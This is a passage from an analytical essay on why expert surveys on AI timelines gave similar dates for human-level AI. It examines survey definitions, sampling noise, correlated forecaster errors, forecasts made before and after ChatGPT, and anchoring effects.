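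That conclusion depends on progress staying at the same pace. Only one of Hanson's experts had seen it speed up, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. ESPAI's similar question also gave much earlier dates, so asking about past progress doesn't always produce estimates of centuries. Hanson's experts were looking back over 20 years, while the median career in the 2016 survey was six years, which may explain much of the difference.

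Bruce Klein's informal 2007 survey of 888 people, which asked for predictions without probabilities, had a median between 2030 and 2050. Michie's, the remaining early survey, had a median of about 2022. Müller and Bostrom list Michie's results as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

Adding all five surveys to the seven early ones would move the middle date only slightly, from 2048 to about 2050. But the seven usual dates span 15 years, while all twelve would run from 2022 to the late 2100s. Choosing only the surveys that fit therefore makes the early surveys seem to agree much more than they did, though it doesn't create the mid-century date.

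Some surveys can be left out for good reason, since a prediction isn't the same as a 50% date. But a strict rule would also exclude most of the surveys that agree. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the early surveys in 2016 and found three common problems: the participants were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly HLMI researchers or enthusiasts, or had not been selected by any objective criterion. Only the TOP100 survey avoided all three. Applying this standard would leave one median from 29 people, so there would be no agreement among early surveys to explain.

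Among the later surveys, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' date of 2074 fits worst. They approached attendees at random at two mainstream AI conferences and at a third on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 45 came from the third conference. Everyone estimated dates for the same five scenarios, which differed in the share of paid human tasks that AI could do at least as well as a typical person, and in whether one broadly capable system had to do them all.

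| Share of tasks | Kind of system | Group forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any number of systems | 12 years | 2030 |
| 90% | Any number of systems | 25 years | 2043 |
| 90% | One broad system | 33 years | 2051 |
| 99% | Any number of systems | 50 years | 2068 |
| 99% | One broad system | 56 years | 2074 |

The scenario with one system doing 90% of tasks is closest to Müller and Bostrom's definition, and its date of 2051 is one year later than the TOP100 date. ESPAI's definition allows any number of machines but requires them to do every task, so the scenario dated 2068 is closest to that definition. The survey can therefore support either close agreement with the early dates or a gap of nearly 20 years, depending on which scenario we choose.

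The chance of a coincidental match also depends on how wide a range counts as agreement. Twelve of the fourteen dates in the main survey table fall between 2040 and 2069, but many pairs of surveys that disagreed would also fall within that range. If two medians could fall anywhere in the next hundred years with equal probability, they would be within ten years of each other 19% of the time. The medians in the table are all between 24 and 56 years after the survey was taken. Two medians placed at random in that narrower range would be within ten years of each other about 53% of the time, so a match between two particular surveys is not surprising. It is more surprising that every group's median falls between 24 and 56 years away, and chance alone doesn't explain that.

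### Differences that cancel out

The best-known early date, 2040, is 21 years before the published ESPAI 2016 date of 2061. We can divide the gap into three steps:

| Step | Change | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| All Müller–Bostrom groups (2040) to TOP100 (2050) | 10 years later | Kind of respondent; 29 answers instead of 170 |
| TOP100 (2050) to ESPAI 2016 raw median (2056) | 6 years later | Respondents, recruitment, definition, answer form, treatment of "never", three years of elapsed time, any real change in expectations |
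| ESPAI 2016 raw median (2056) to published date (2061) | 5 years later | People who gave probabilities added; curves averaged |

Each step mixes several changes, so we can't attribute ten years of the gap to the respondents, six to the definition and five to the calculation. Even a step that changed only one thing could have a different size if we took the steps in another order.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' results show why. After adjusting for job, region and gender, they found that attendees of the human-level AI conference gave waits about half as long as other attendees did, both for one system doing 90% of tasks and for one doing 99%. Halving a long wait removes more years than halving a short one, so the effect of changing respondents depends on the definition. Suppose AGI specialists always give half the wait that other researchers do, and a stricter definition makes everyone's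 wait 50% longer:

| | Looser definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| AGI specialists | 20 years | 30 years |
| Other researchers | 40 years | 60 years |

Going from specialists with the looser definition to other researchers with the stricter one adds 40 years. The respondents account for 20 of those years if we change them first, but 30 if we change the definition first. The definition accounts for the rest in each case. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single figure for the respondents' share of the gap. For the real surveys, we can't calculate the split with the definition changed first, because nobody asked the AGI group ESPAI's question.

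The step from 2050 to 2056 is the one where a real change in expectations could be hidden. We can write it roughly as a sum:

6 = r + d + t + c + n

Here r is the effect of different respondents and recruitment, d the effect of the stricter definition, t the effect of three years passing without HLMI, c the real change in expectations, and n noise. Smaller differences, such as the answer form, would add more terms.

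There is some reason to think c was negative, meaning researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner. Most respondents in 2016 thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. The median respondent had a six-year career, so the second half was almost exactly the period between the two surveys. AI Impacts called the later date surprising given the progress in machine learning since the previous survey, though less so because the definition had changed. Walsh also thought that recent advances might have led people to expect HLMI sooner.

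Whether the stricter definition hid such a change depends on d. Suppose r and n are zero and t is two years. If respondents ignored the stricter definition, d is zero and expectations shifted later by four years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave a median of 32.5 years for one system doing 90% of tasks and 50 years for one doing 99%, a difference of 17.5 years. If d is that large, expectations shifted earlier by more than 13 years. But those respondents, unlike the ones in the TOP100 and ESPAI surveys, saw both targets together, which made the difference easy to notice.

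The standard error of the difference between the two medians is about nine years, under the assumptions used for the sampling ranges above. That is larger than the six-year difference, so we couldn't tell whether expectations had changed even if we knew d exactly.

Walsh's 2017 survey comes closest to a test, because it kept Müller and Bostrom's definition, which makes d zero. If faster progress had brought expectations forward and only the new wording had hidden the change, Walsh's AI experts should have given a date before 2050, but they gave 2061. This counts against a hidden shift, but not decisively, because differences in respondents, answer options and question order could have made the date later.

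Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating the same questionnaire later. Sending it to the same 100 people in 2016 would have removed most of the other sources of difference between the surveys, but with a similar number of replies, the results would still have been noisy.

The match between ESPAI 2016 and 2022 is harder to attribute to differences that cancelled out, because the two surveys asked almost identical questions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains. However, the six years that passed without HLMI could still have offset a small rise in optimism.

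## Whether the forecasters were responding to the same evidence

Chance doesn't explain why every group in the main comparison put its median date between 24 and 56 years ahead. The groups may have given similar answers because they had similar information. That argument has four steps:

1. Respondents before and after 2016 saw much the same evidence about how hard human-level AI is to build.
2. Their answers depended on that evidence.
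3. Groups that see similar evidence arrive at similar dates.
4. The dates from the two periods are therefore close.

Respondents in both periods had much of the same evidence. They knew that AI had taken longer than its founders hoped, that computing power had grown enormously, and that machines could do some hard things while failing at many easy ones.

But people can arrive at very different dates from the same evidence. Grace and colleagues list forecasts that other researchers calculated from explicit models, using the same public record. The median was 2052 for a model based on comparisons with biology, 2064 for one based on whole brain emulation, after 2100 for two others and after 3000 for one based on research insights. Individual survey respondents also disagree by decades. The argument therefore holds only if each group had a similar mix of ways of reading the evidence, which is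 plausible for researchers trained in the same field.

If forecasters base their dates on evidence, they should change them when a development surprises them and bears on the hardest parts of building HLMI. Their dates already account for the progress they expected. A large change after a surprise would support the view that forecasts depend on evidence. An unchanged date is harder to interpret, because forecasters may have expected the news, considered it irrelevant to HLMI, or ignored it.

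### Little movement from 2016 to 2022

The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and machines became much better at handling text in these years. Yet the ESPAI date moved only from 2061 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues compared new respondents in 2019 with the 2016 sample and found that the date had moved from 2058 to 2060.

Comparing two different samples can hide changes of mind, so Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their answers from a little over three years earlier. The group date for those 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant.

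If the yearly chance of HLMI is constant, three uneventful years should move the date about three years later. The other 11 years of delay are the opposite of what we'd expect if recent progress had impressed these researchers. The panel was also slightly unusual, in that only 14% of the people who replied had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates, so this may help explain why the panel started at 2062 instead of 2058, but it doesn't explain why its date then moved. With only 49 people, the result is weak evidence of growing pessimism, but it gives no sign that individual researchers had moved their forecasts earlier.

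The same survey found a large change on a narrower question. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, the date for a 50% chance was 2034, which is 25 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers may explain the change. Respondents also became more optimistic about machines assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song.

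The HLMI date can stay still through such changes because HLMI requires machines to do every task. If machines will master n tasks in the years T₁ to Tₙ, then

T(HLMI) = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to write novels in 2050, wire houses in 2060, and do every other task before 2060. The forecast for HLMI is then 2060. If the forecaster sees a new language model and moves the date for novels to 2034, the forecast for HLMI is still 2060, because the date for wiring houses hasn't changed.

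This doesn't fully explain the bestseller result, because in 2016 the bestseller didn't look like an early milestone. Its date was 2059, a year after HLMI, so respondents seem to have thought that writing a successful novel would take something close to human-level intelligence. By 2019 they may have decided that a machine could do it without being able to do everything else, which would give them little reason to change their forecast for HLMI.

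A less charitable explanation is that people answered the two questions without connecting them. In support of this, respondents' milestone dates did not correlate significantly with their HLMI dates.

Respondents' views on the pace of research also suggest that the years before 2022 were less surprising than we might assume. The share of ESPAI respondents who said progress in their area had sped up during their careers fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, while the share who said it had slowed down rose from 10% to 18%. If progress since 2016 had gone roughly as researchers expected, it was reasonable for their forecast date to stay nearly the same.

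### The fall between 2022 and 2023

The next survey came about 14 months later, after the release of ChatGPT, two widely signed public letters about AI safety and governments' first serious moves to regulate AI. The 50% date for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested this change among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers. They found p = .0001, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about once in 10,000 times if the two groups had the same underlying average. The 48-year fall in the FAOL date was also significant (p = .0052).

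This shift is the best evidence that the answers depend on events. The HLMI question was the same, and the wider set of conferences made almost no difference, so researchers' expectations must have changed. The survey can't show whether they changed because of the technology or the publicity around it. A researcher could have learned from ChatGPT that one system can handle many kinds of task, or could have heard more colleagues talk as if human-level AI were close.

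Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecasts for 21 moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average shift of 1.0 years earlier. The paper gives a standard error of 0.18 for that average, but dividing the standard deviation of 2.0 by the square root of 32 gives about 0.35. The shift is clearly above zero with either figure.

A one-year shift on tasks can be consistent with a 13-year shift on HLMI, because most of the tasks were much closer to begin with. Suppose researchers in 2023 decided that AI was advancing one and a half times as fast as they had thought in 2022. A task they had expected AI to be able to do in 2029 would then be four years away instead of six, which moves its date to 2027. HLMI, which they had expected in 2059, would be 24 years away instead of 36, which moves its date to 2047.

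A single change in how fast forecasters expect progress to be could therefore move a near date by two years and a distant one by 12. The actual shift on tasks was about half what this example suggests, and a change in expected speed doesn't explain why 11 tasks moved later. Sampling noise could explain some of those, since the 2022 survey had about a quarter as many participants as the 2023 survey.

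Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought HLMI was closer than those surveyed in 2016 had, but they thought most of the individual tasks were further off. Of 18 tasks that ESPAI also included in 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Respondents also gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

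Some forecasts moved later partly because the 2023 survey reused old milestones. It kept every task from 2016, including any that AI could already do. A respondent in 2023 can't sensibly give a date before 2023, so a task that people in 2016 expected in 2021 could only move later. Some tasks may also have proved harder than researchers expected. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts for most of the 2016 milestones had moved earlier by 2019, but they changed the wording and combined answers differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

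### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts ran another ESPAI round in late 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its report on that round, describes advanced AI in its title as "sooner than we thought". The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, also moved, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026, using answers from April and May. The answers came from its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The median year for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

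The experts' date is the same as the TOP100 group's in 2013, but the question was different. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as human labor. Because it leaves out physical work, forecasters with the same expectations should give an earlier date for it than for ESPAI's "every task".

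The date is also conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, with a median of 80%, and then a year on the assumption that it would. Among experts, the conditional forecast reached 25% in 2039, 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. To remove the condition, we can treat the medians as one person's forecast:

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t, if it arrives before 2100)

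The left side reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That probability is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the closest match to an ordinary median date from this panel is about 2057, seven years later than the published date.

The answer also depends on what the panel will think, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. Someone who expects it in 2045 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. Questions like this are easy to misread. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised an earlier report after an error involving a question that required predicting other people's opinions.

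The panel gives better evidence of change when the same people answer the same question twice. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The increases are modest, but they are in the direction that faster progress would suggest.

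Forecasters who follow one kind of evidence closely can change their forecasts much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most optimistic of them gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's own contribution. This small group specializes in forecasting rapid AI progress, so their dates don't represent the views of researchers in general. But their revision shows how forecasts can respond to evidence when people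 say in advance what they are watching.

The institute's panel answered in the spring, before that estimate and the autumn's mathematical results. If its members base their dates on evidence, they should give earlier ones the next time they answer the same question.

### Whether the forecasts matched events

Surveys can agree with each other and still be wrong. If HLMI arrives in 2035, the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI forecasts will have been within a year of each other but about 25 years too late. The 2023 forecast, which differed from both, will have been closer. No one can check the HLMI forecasts yet, but the dates given in some narrower forecasts have passed.

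Mathematics provides the clearest case. Respondents to ESPAI 2023 gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, so respondents put both after 2033. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in the 2024 round, the median date for solving a long-standing problem of that kind was about 2054.

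In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. The ESPAI question asked only when the best-resourced laboratories could solve such a problem with AI within a year if they chose to, so the milestone was feasible by September 2026 at the latest, at least 27 years before the 2024 median forecast.

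If the yearly chance was constant, a forecast of a 50% chance of success by 2054 implied about a 4% chance by September 2026. Events that good forecasters give a 4% chance sometimes happen, so one miss doesn't prove the method is bad. We need to know whether other forecasts missed in the same direction.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table includes Todd's own forecasts, some of which were more optimistic than most.

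| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by how long they take a human expert (expert panel) | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
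| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel's forecast for software tasks is especially telling, because AI nearly reached the year-end figure before the survey had closed.

Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd finds that most of them correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their errors were mainly about what AI can do, which is also the subject of the ESPAI question about HLMI.

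These results make it more likely that the HLMI dates are too late, but we can't tell from them by how much. They all concern work on a computer, while HLMI also includes surgery and house wiring. HLMI also doesn't strictly depend on the mathematical milestone, because its definition compares machines with human workers, and no human had solved the fluid-flow problem either.

### How much a thousand experts add

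Large surveys may seem more trustworthy because so many experts took part. How much the numbers help depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n experts gives a date whose error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts who would give an equally precise average. Setting the two variances equal gives

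effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 experts and a correlation r of 0.2, the effective number of independent experts is 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. Adding more experts brings the effective number closer to 1/r but never above it.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (TOP100) | 29 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 352 (ESPAI 2016) | 352 | 19.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
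| 1,714 (ESPAI 2023) | 1,714 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average forecast of the 1,714 people who gave dates for HLMI in the 2023 survey would be barely more accurate than that of the 29 in the TOP100 group. If each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 years, the average of 1,000 forecasts would typically be wrong by about eight months if the errors were independent, but by nine years if their correlation were 0.2. The formula is for averages, but an error that everyone shares moves the median just as much.

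A large sample is still useful for finding out what researchers believe. The 2023 survey measured the median opinion to within a few years, which a survey of 29 people couldn't do. But a large sample can't remove an error that most of the field shares.

Nobody knows the real value of r for HLMI dates. The wide disagreement among respondents does not show that it is low, because they could differ by decades and still be 15 years too late on average. To estimate the shared part of the error, we would need many forecasts with known outcomes. Todd's results suggest that this part is substantial, since most of the misses were in the same direction. However, the same burst of progress caused many of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to several.

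The formula also shows that a second survey adds little if its respondents share the errors of the first. Going from 1,000 experts to 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 raises the effective number from 4.98 to 4.99. If two such surveys agree on 2060, the second gives almost no extra reason to believe that date, because they would agree whether the shared view was right or wrong. People who think differently from each other add much more. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 count as about seven independent ones, more than any number of experts can reach at 0.2.

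## Whether the answers were anchored

The dates could also be similar because anchoring pulled respondents in different years toward the same number, whatever evidence they had.

### What anchoring is and what resembles it

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. A 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, or about 0.36 points for each point on the wheel. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

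People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Students who saw the problem written from 8 down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw it written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

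Three other habits can make answers cluster in much the same way:

- **Copying colleagues.** A researcher gives the date that others in the field give, to avoid looking foolish.
- **Rounding.** Someone who thinks HLMI is 37 years away writes "40".
- **Relying on a published forecast.** Someone reads that researchers expect HLMI by 2060 and treats this as evidence, which is reasonable if the forecasters know something.

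Unlike all of these, anchoring works even when people know the number is irrelevant, as they did with the wheel. Each possible anchor in a timeline survey should produce its own pattern in the answers.

| Possible anchor | Example | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Round distance | 20, 30 or 50 years | Every survey gives the same distance |
| Period printed in the question | 10, 20 and 40 years in ESPAI | People who see the periods answer differently from people who don't |
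| Well-known date | 2029, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date for passing the Turing test | Every survey gives a date near that year |
| Earlier survey result | 2061, from ESPAI 2016 | Each new date stays close to the last one published |

### The claim that AI is always the same distance away

Of the possible anchors, a round number of years ahead has attracted the most attention. Before presenting their own results, Müller and Bostrom wrote that AI predictions "tend to cluster around 'in 25 years or so'", no matter when one asks. Their footnote cites a collection of published predictions that two other researchers had already analysed, so the remark and that analysis are not independent evidence.

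That analysis was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs.

The first belief, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. It found little support, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second belief is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the predictions they labelled as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) of the rest. They called the expert figure weak evidence for the belief.

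They also described a possible motive for predicting that human-level AI is about 20 years away. Such a prediction makes a researcher's work seem relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong during that researcher's current career. Choosing a date for this reason would be calculated rather than anchored, and the motive should affect anonymous surveys less than public statements.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Some people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups. The similarity between the groups therefore doesn't show that experts and non-experts use the same rule of thumb.

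The collection also contained duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, and survey medians entered as if they were one person's view. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how removing these and making other corrections reduced the 95 predictions to 65. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the predictor's field, and Grace published the results:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
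|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In the original count, 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year band. In the recount, the same share spanned 15 years, so the predictions were less concentrated than they first seemed.

Some predictions would fall 10 to 25 years out even if nobody favoured that range. The median predicted wait in the cleaned collection was 30 years. A lognormal curve with that median, and with 22% of predictions beyond 75 years, puts about 26% between 10 and 25 years. The actual share was ten points higher, and with 65 predictions, chance would produce an excess that large about 6% of the time. Among AI researchers outside AGI, who most resemble the later survey respondents, the share was 27%, close to the curve's 26%. It therefore seems that mainly AGI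 researchers and futurists favoured 10 to 25 years.

Those groups may also have influenced each other. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy found that about 70% of the individual forecasts it had graphed came from the earliest AI scientists, the people Kruel interviewed, and a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Members of a close group could easily give similar dates because they read and repeat each other's forecasts.

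Armstrong and Sotala also argued that newer predictions repeated old mistakes. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and the distribution of how far ahead they had placed AI was much like that of the whole collection, which suggested that people were still predicting in the same way. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, all the ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two-thirds of the 20-year ones and one-third of the 30-year ones. Ten-year predictions would then make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though people had predicted in the same way throughout. So if the failed predictions resemble the whole collection, the way people predict has probably changed.

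AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait, which gives the fixed-distance claim some support. But most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the period, which is too short for a good test. The six made before 1980 all gave waits below the 30-year median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. AI Impacts considers the evidence for the claim weak. It also notes that a reasonable forecaster could keep predicting the same wait as time passes, for example by believing that a breakthrough is equally likely each year.

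The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) revived the claim with a different number in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He appealed to "Platt's law", an observation from the 1980s that thirty years is the wait people forecasting AI find reasonable. He was criticizing a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which compared the computing needed for advanced AI with that used by brains and evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, 32 years after it was written.

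Cotra had to estimate inputs to her model, and Yudkowsky suggested that a psychologically natural answer had guided the result. A modeller could anchor in this way by adjusting uncertain inputs until the output looks sensible. But one forecast near 30 years is little evidence that this happened, and Yudkowsky's main objections to the report don't depend on Platt's law.

### Whether the survey distances fit

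Surveys provide a better test than collected predictions, because the researchers chose when to ask and whom to invite. In the best-known surveys, the median date was 28 years away for the combined Müller–Bostrom groups, 45 in ESPAI 2016, 41 in 2019, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If experts always gave a date the same number of years away, that number should not have grown by more than half and then almost halved within 11 years.

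The full set of fourteen survey results doesn't fit the usual versions of the claim either. Only three of the distances are within five years of 25 years, and only two are within five years of 30. Eight are within five years of 40, so "about 40 years" would have fit better, but nobody proposed that number before seeing the results.

Between 2016 and 2022, the distance to the predicted date shrank by about one year for each year that passed, which is what a fixed calendar date would produce. An anchor near 2060 could explain this, but 2060 and 2061 were not typical answers, since the raw medians were 2056 and about 2054. Anyone anchored on 2061 must have got that date from the published results.

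Well-known predictions don't explain the answers any better. All fourteen median dates are 6 to 45 years later than Kurzweil's prediction of 2029. Public predictions in general also seem to have had limited influence. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Anchoring could still have made the survey dates earlier than they would otherwise have been.

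### Numbers on the page

The Müller–Bostrom questionnaire and invitation gave no earlier survey results. However, the number 30 could have anchored answers, because all the questions were on a single web page and the next one asked about superintelligence within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. The pooled median for HLMI was 28 years away, but the TOP100 group saw the same page and gave a median of 37 years, so the "30" can't have had a strong and uniform effect.

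In ESPAI, only the fixed-years question listed time periods, and Grace and colleagues kept each participant on one form of the question throughout the survey. The participants whose answers are easiest to compare with Müller and Bostrom's got the other form, so the listed periods can't explain why the raw medians of those two groups are close.

The two forms produced different dates, and Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar difference in 1974. They asked one group for values that an unknown quantity had a 10% or 90% chance of falling below. They then gave that group's median answers to a second group and asked for the odds. The second group should have given odds of about 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people given a value start from even odds and adjust too little.

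That explanation doesn't fit ESPAI. In 2016, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. If those who gave probabilities had started from even odds, they should also have given about 50% for 40 years, but their median was 30%. They may instead have started from zero, since HLMI doesn't exist yet, and moved up too little. Respondents who gave years might likewise have started from the present and moved forward too little. Together, these habits would produce the gap in ESPAI, but nobody has shown that respondents reasoned this way.

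The questions on full automation of labor show a clearer sign of anchoring. In the 2016 results from AI Impacts, the median estimates for automating all occupations were 50, 90 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. These were almost the same as the medians for the occupation that people had just named as one of the last to be automated, which were 50, 100 and 200 years. But people asked about HLMI didn't see those questions, so this anchor can't explain why the HLMI dates agree.

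These framing effects show that small changes to a question can move answers by decades. They don't show that all the surveys shared an anchor, and in one respect they suggest there wasn't one. If most researchers had the same date in mind, their answers to different versions of the question should have been closer together, but the 2023 respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI.

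### How much respondents had thought about the date

Anchoring is more likely when people have little else to base an answer on. Armstrong and Sotala point out that most AI experts never get feedback on their timeline predictions, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about the date of HLMI before the survey. Grace and colleagues estimate that the whole survey, which included many other questions, took a median of 16 minutes.

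This suggests that most people used a quick rule of thumb. It also makes earlier surveys a less likely anchor, because someone who has rarely thought about the subject probably doesn't remember that the last survey's result was 2060. The links in the invitations made the old dates easy to find, but the team doesn't report how many people looked. People can use a rule such as "a few decades" or "within my lifetime" without knowing about any survey. Such a rule could keep the medians between about 20 and 60 years away without making them agree on a particular date.

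Researchers' beliefs about their colleagues also suggest that few had studied the results. In 2016, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. More than half chose "not much", although their forecasts varied widely. If the 2016 answers were spread in the same proportions as those from 2023, only about a fifth were within ten years of the 40-year median. Many respondents probably didn't know how much forecasts in the field differed, though some may count a 20-year difference as "not much".

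This also makes deliberate copying less likely. To match their colleagues, respondents would have needed to know what those colleagues thought, and successful copying would have made the answers more alike. Many respondents may have assumed that their own rule of thumb was the normal one.

### What the 2023 drop shows about anchors

The fall in the forecast date from 2060 to 2047 is the best evidence against a strong anchor. The 2022 results were public, yet later respondents gave a much earlier date. So if respondents were anchored, either the anchor was weak enough that they changed their answers in response to news, or it was easily replaced by another.

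A simple model shows how much anchoring the drop allows. Suppose people give weight w to an anchor, A, and the rest to their own view, V:

answer = wA + (1 − w)V

If the anchor stays the same and people's own view changes, the answer moves by only 1 − w times that change. In the wheel experiment, w was about 0.36. If everyone in 2023 had been anchored that strongly on 2060, a 13-year drop in the answer would mean their own view had dropped by about 20 years, to 2040. So the drop is compatible with a moderately strong anchor, which would have hidden part of the change in people's own view.

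That calculation assumes everyone knew the earlier date. If only one person in ten did, the average weight would be about 0.04, and anchoring would have hidden about half a year of the change. Since so few respondents had thought much about timing, the smaller figure is probably closer to the truth.

Respondents could still have been anchored, but to a new number. Several forecasts were public by the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues list median dates of 2039 from Metaculus, 2040 from Cotra's updated forecast and 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety. The raw median among ESPAI respondents who gave years was also 2043. Before the 2022 round, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had published a forecast of 2060, the same as that round's combined date.

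Public forecasts have since moved again. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and says the discussion mostly ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If the next surveys give dates in that range, supporters of anchoring could argue that these public forecasts caused the answers.

Researchers' and forecasters' estimates would move together even without anchoring if both groups were responding to the same progress in AI. And if any new number can replace the old anchor, anchoring can explain any result after the fact. Testing it would require naming the anchor before the survey and predicting how far it would shift the answers.

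### How to test for anchoring

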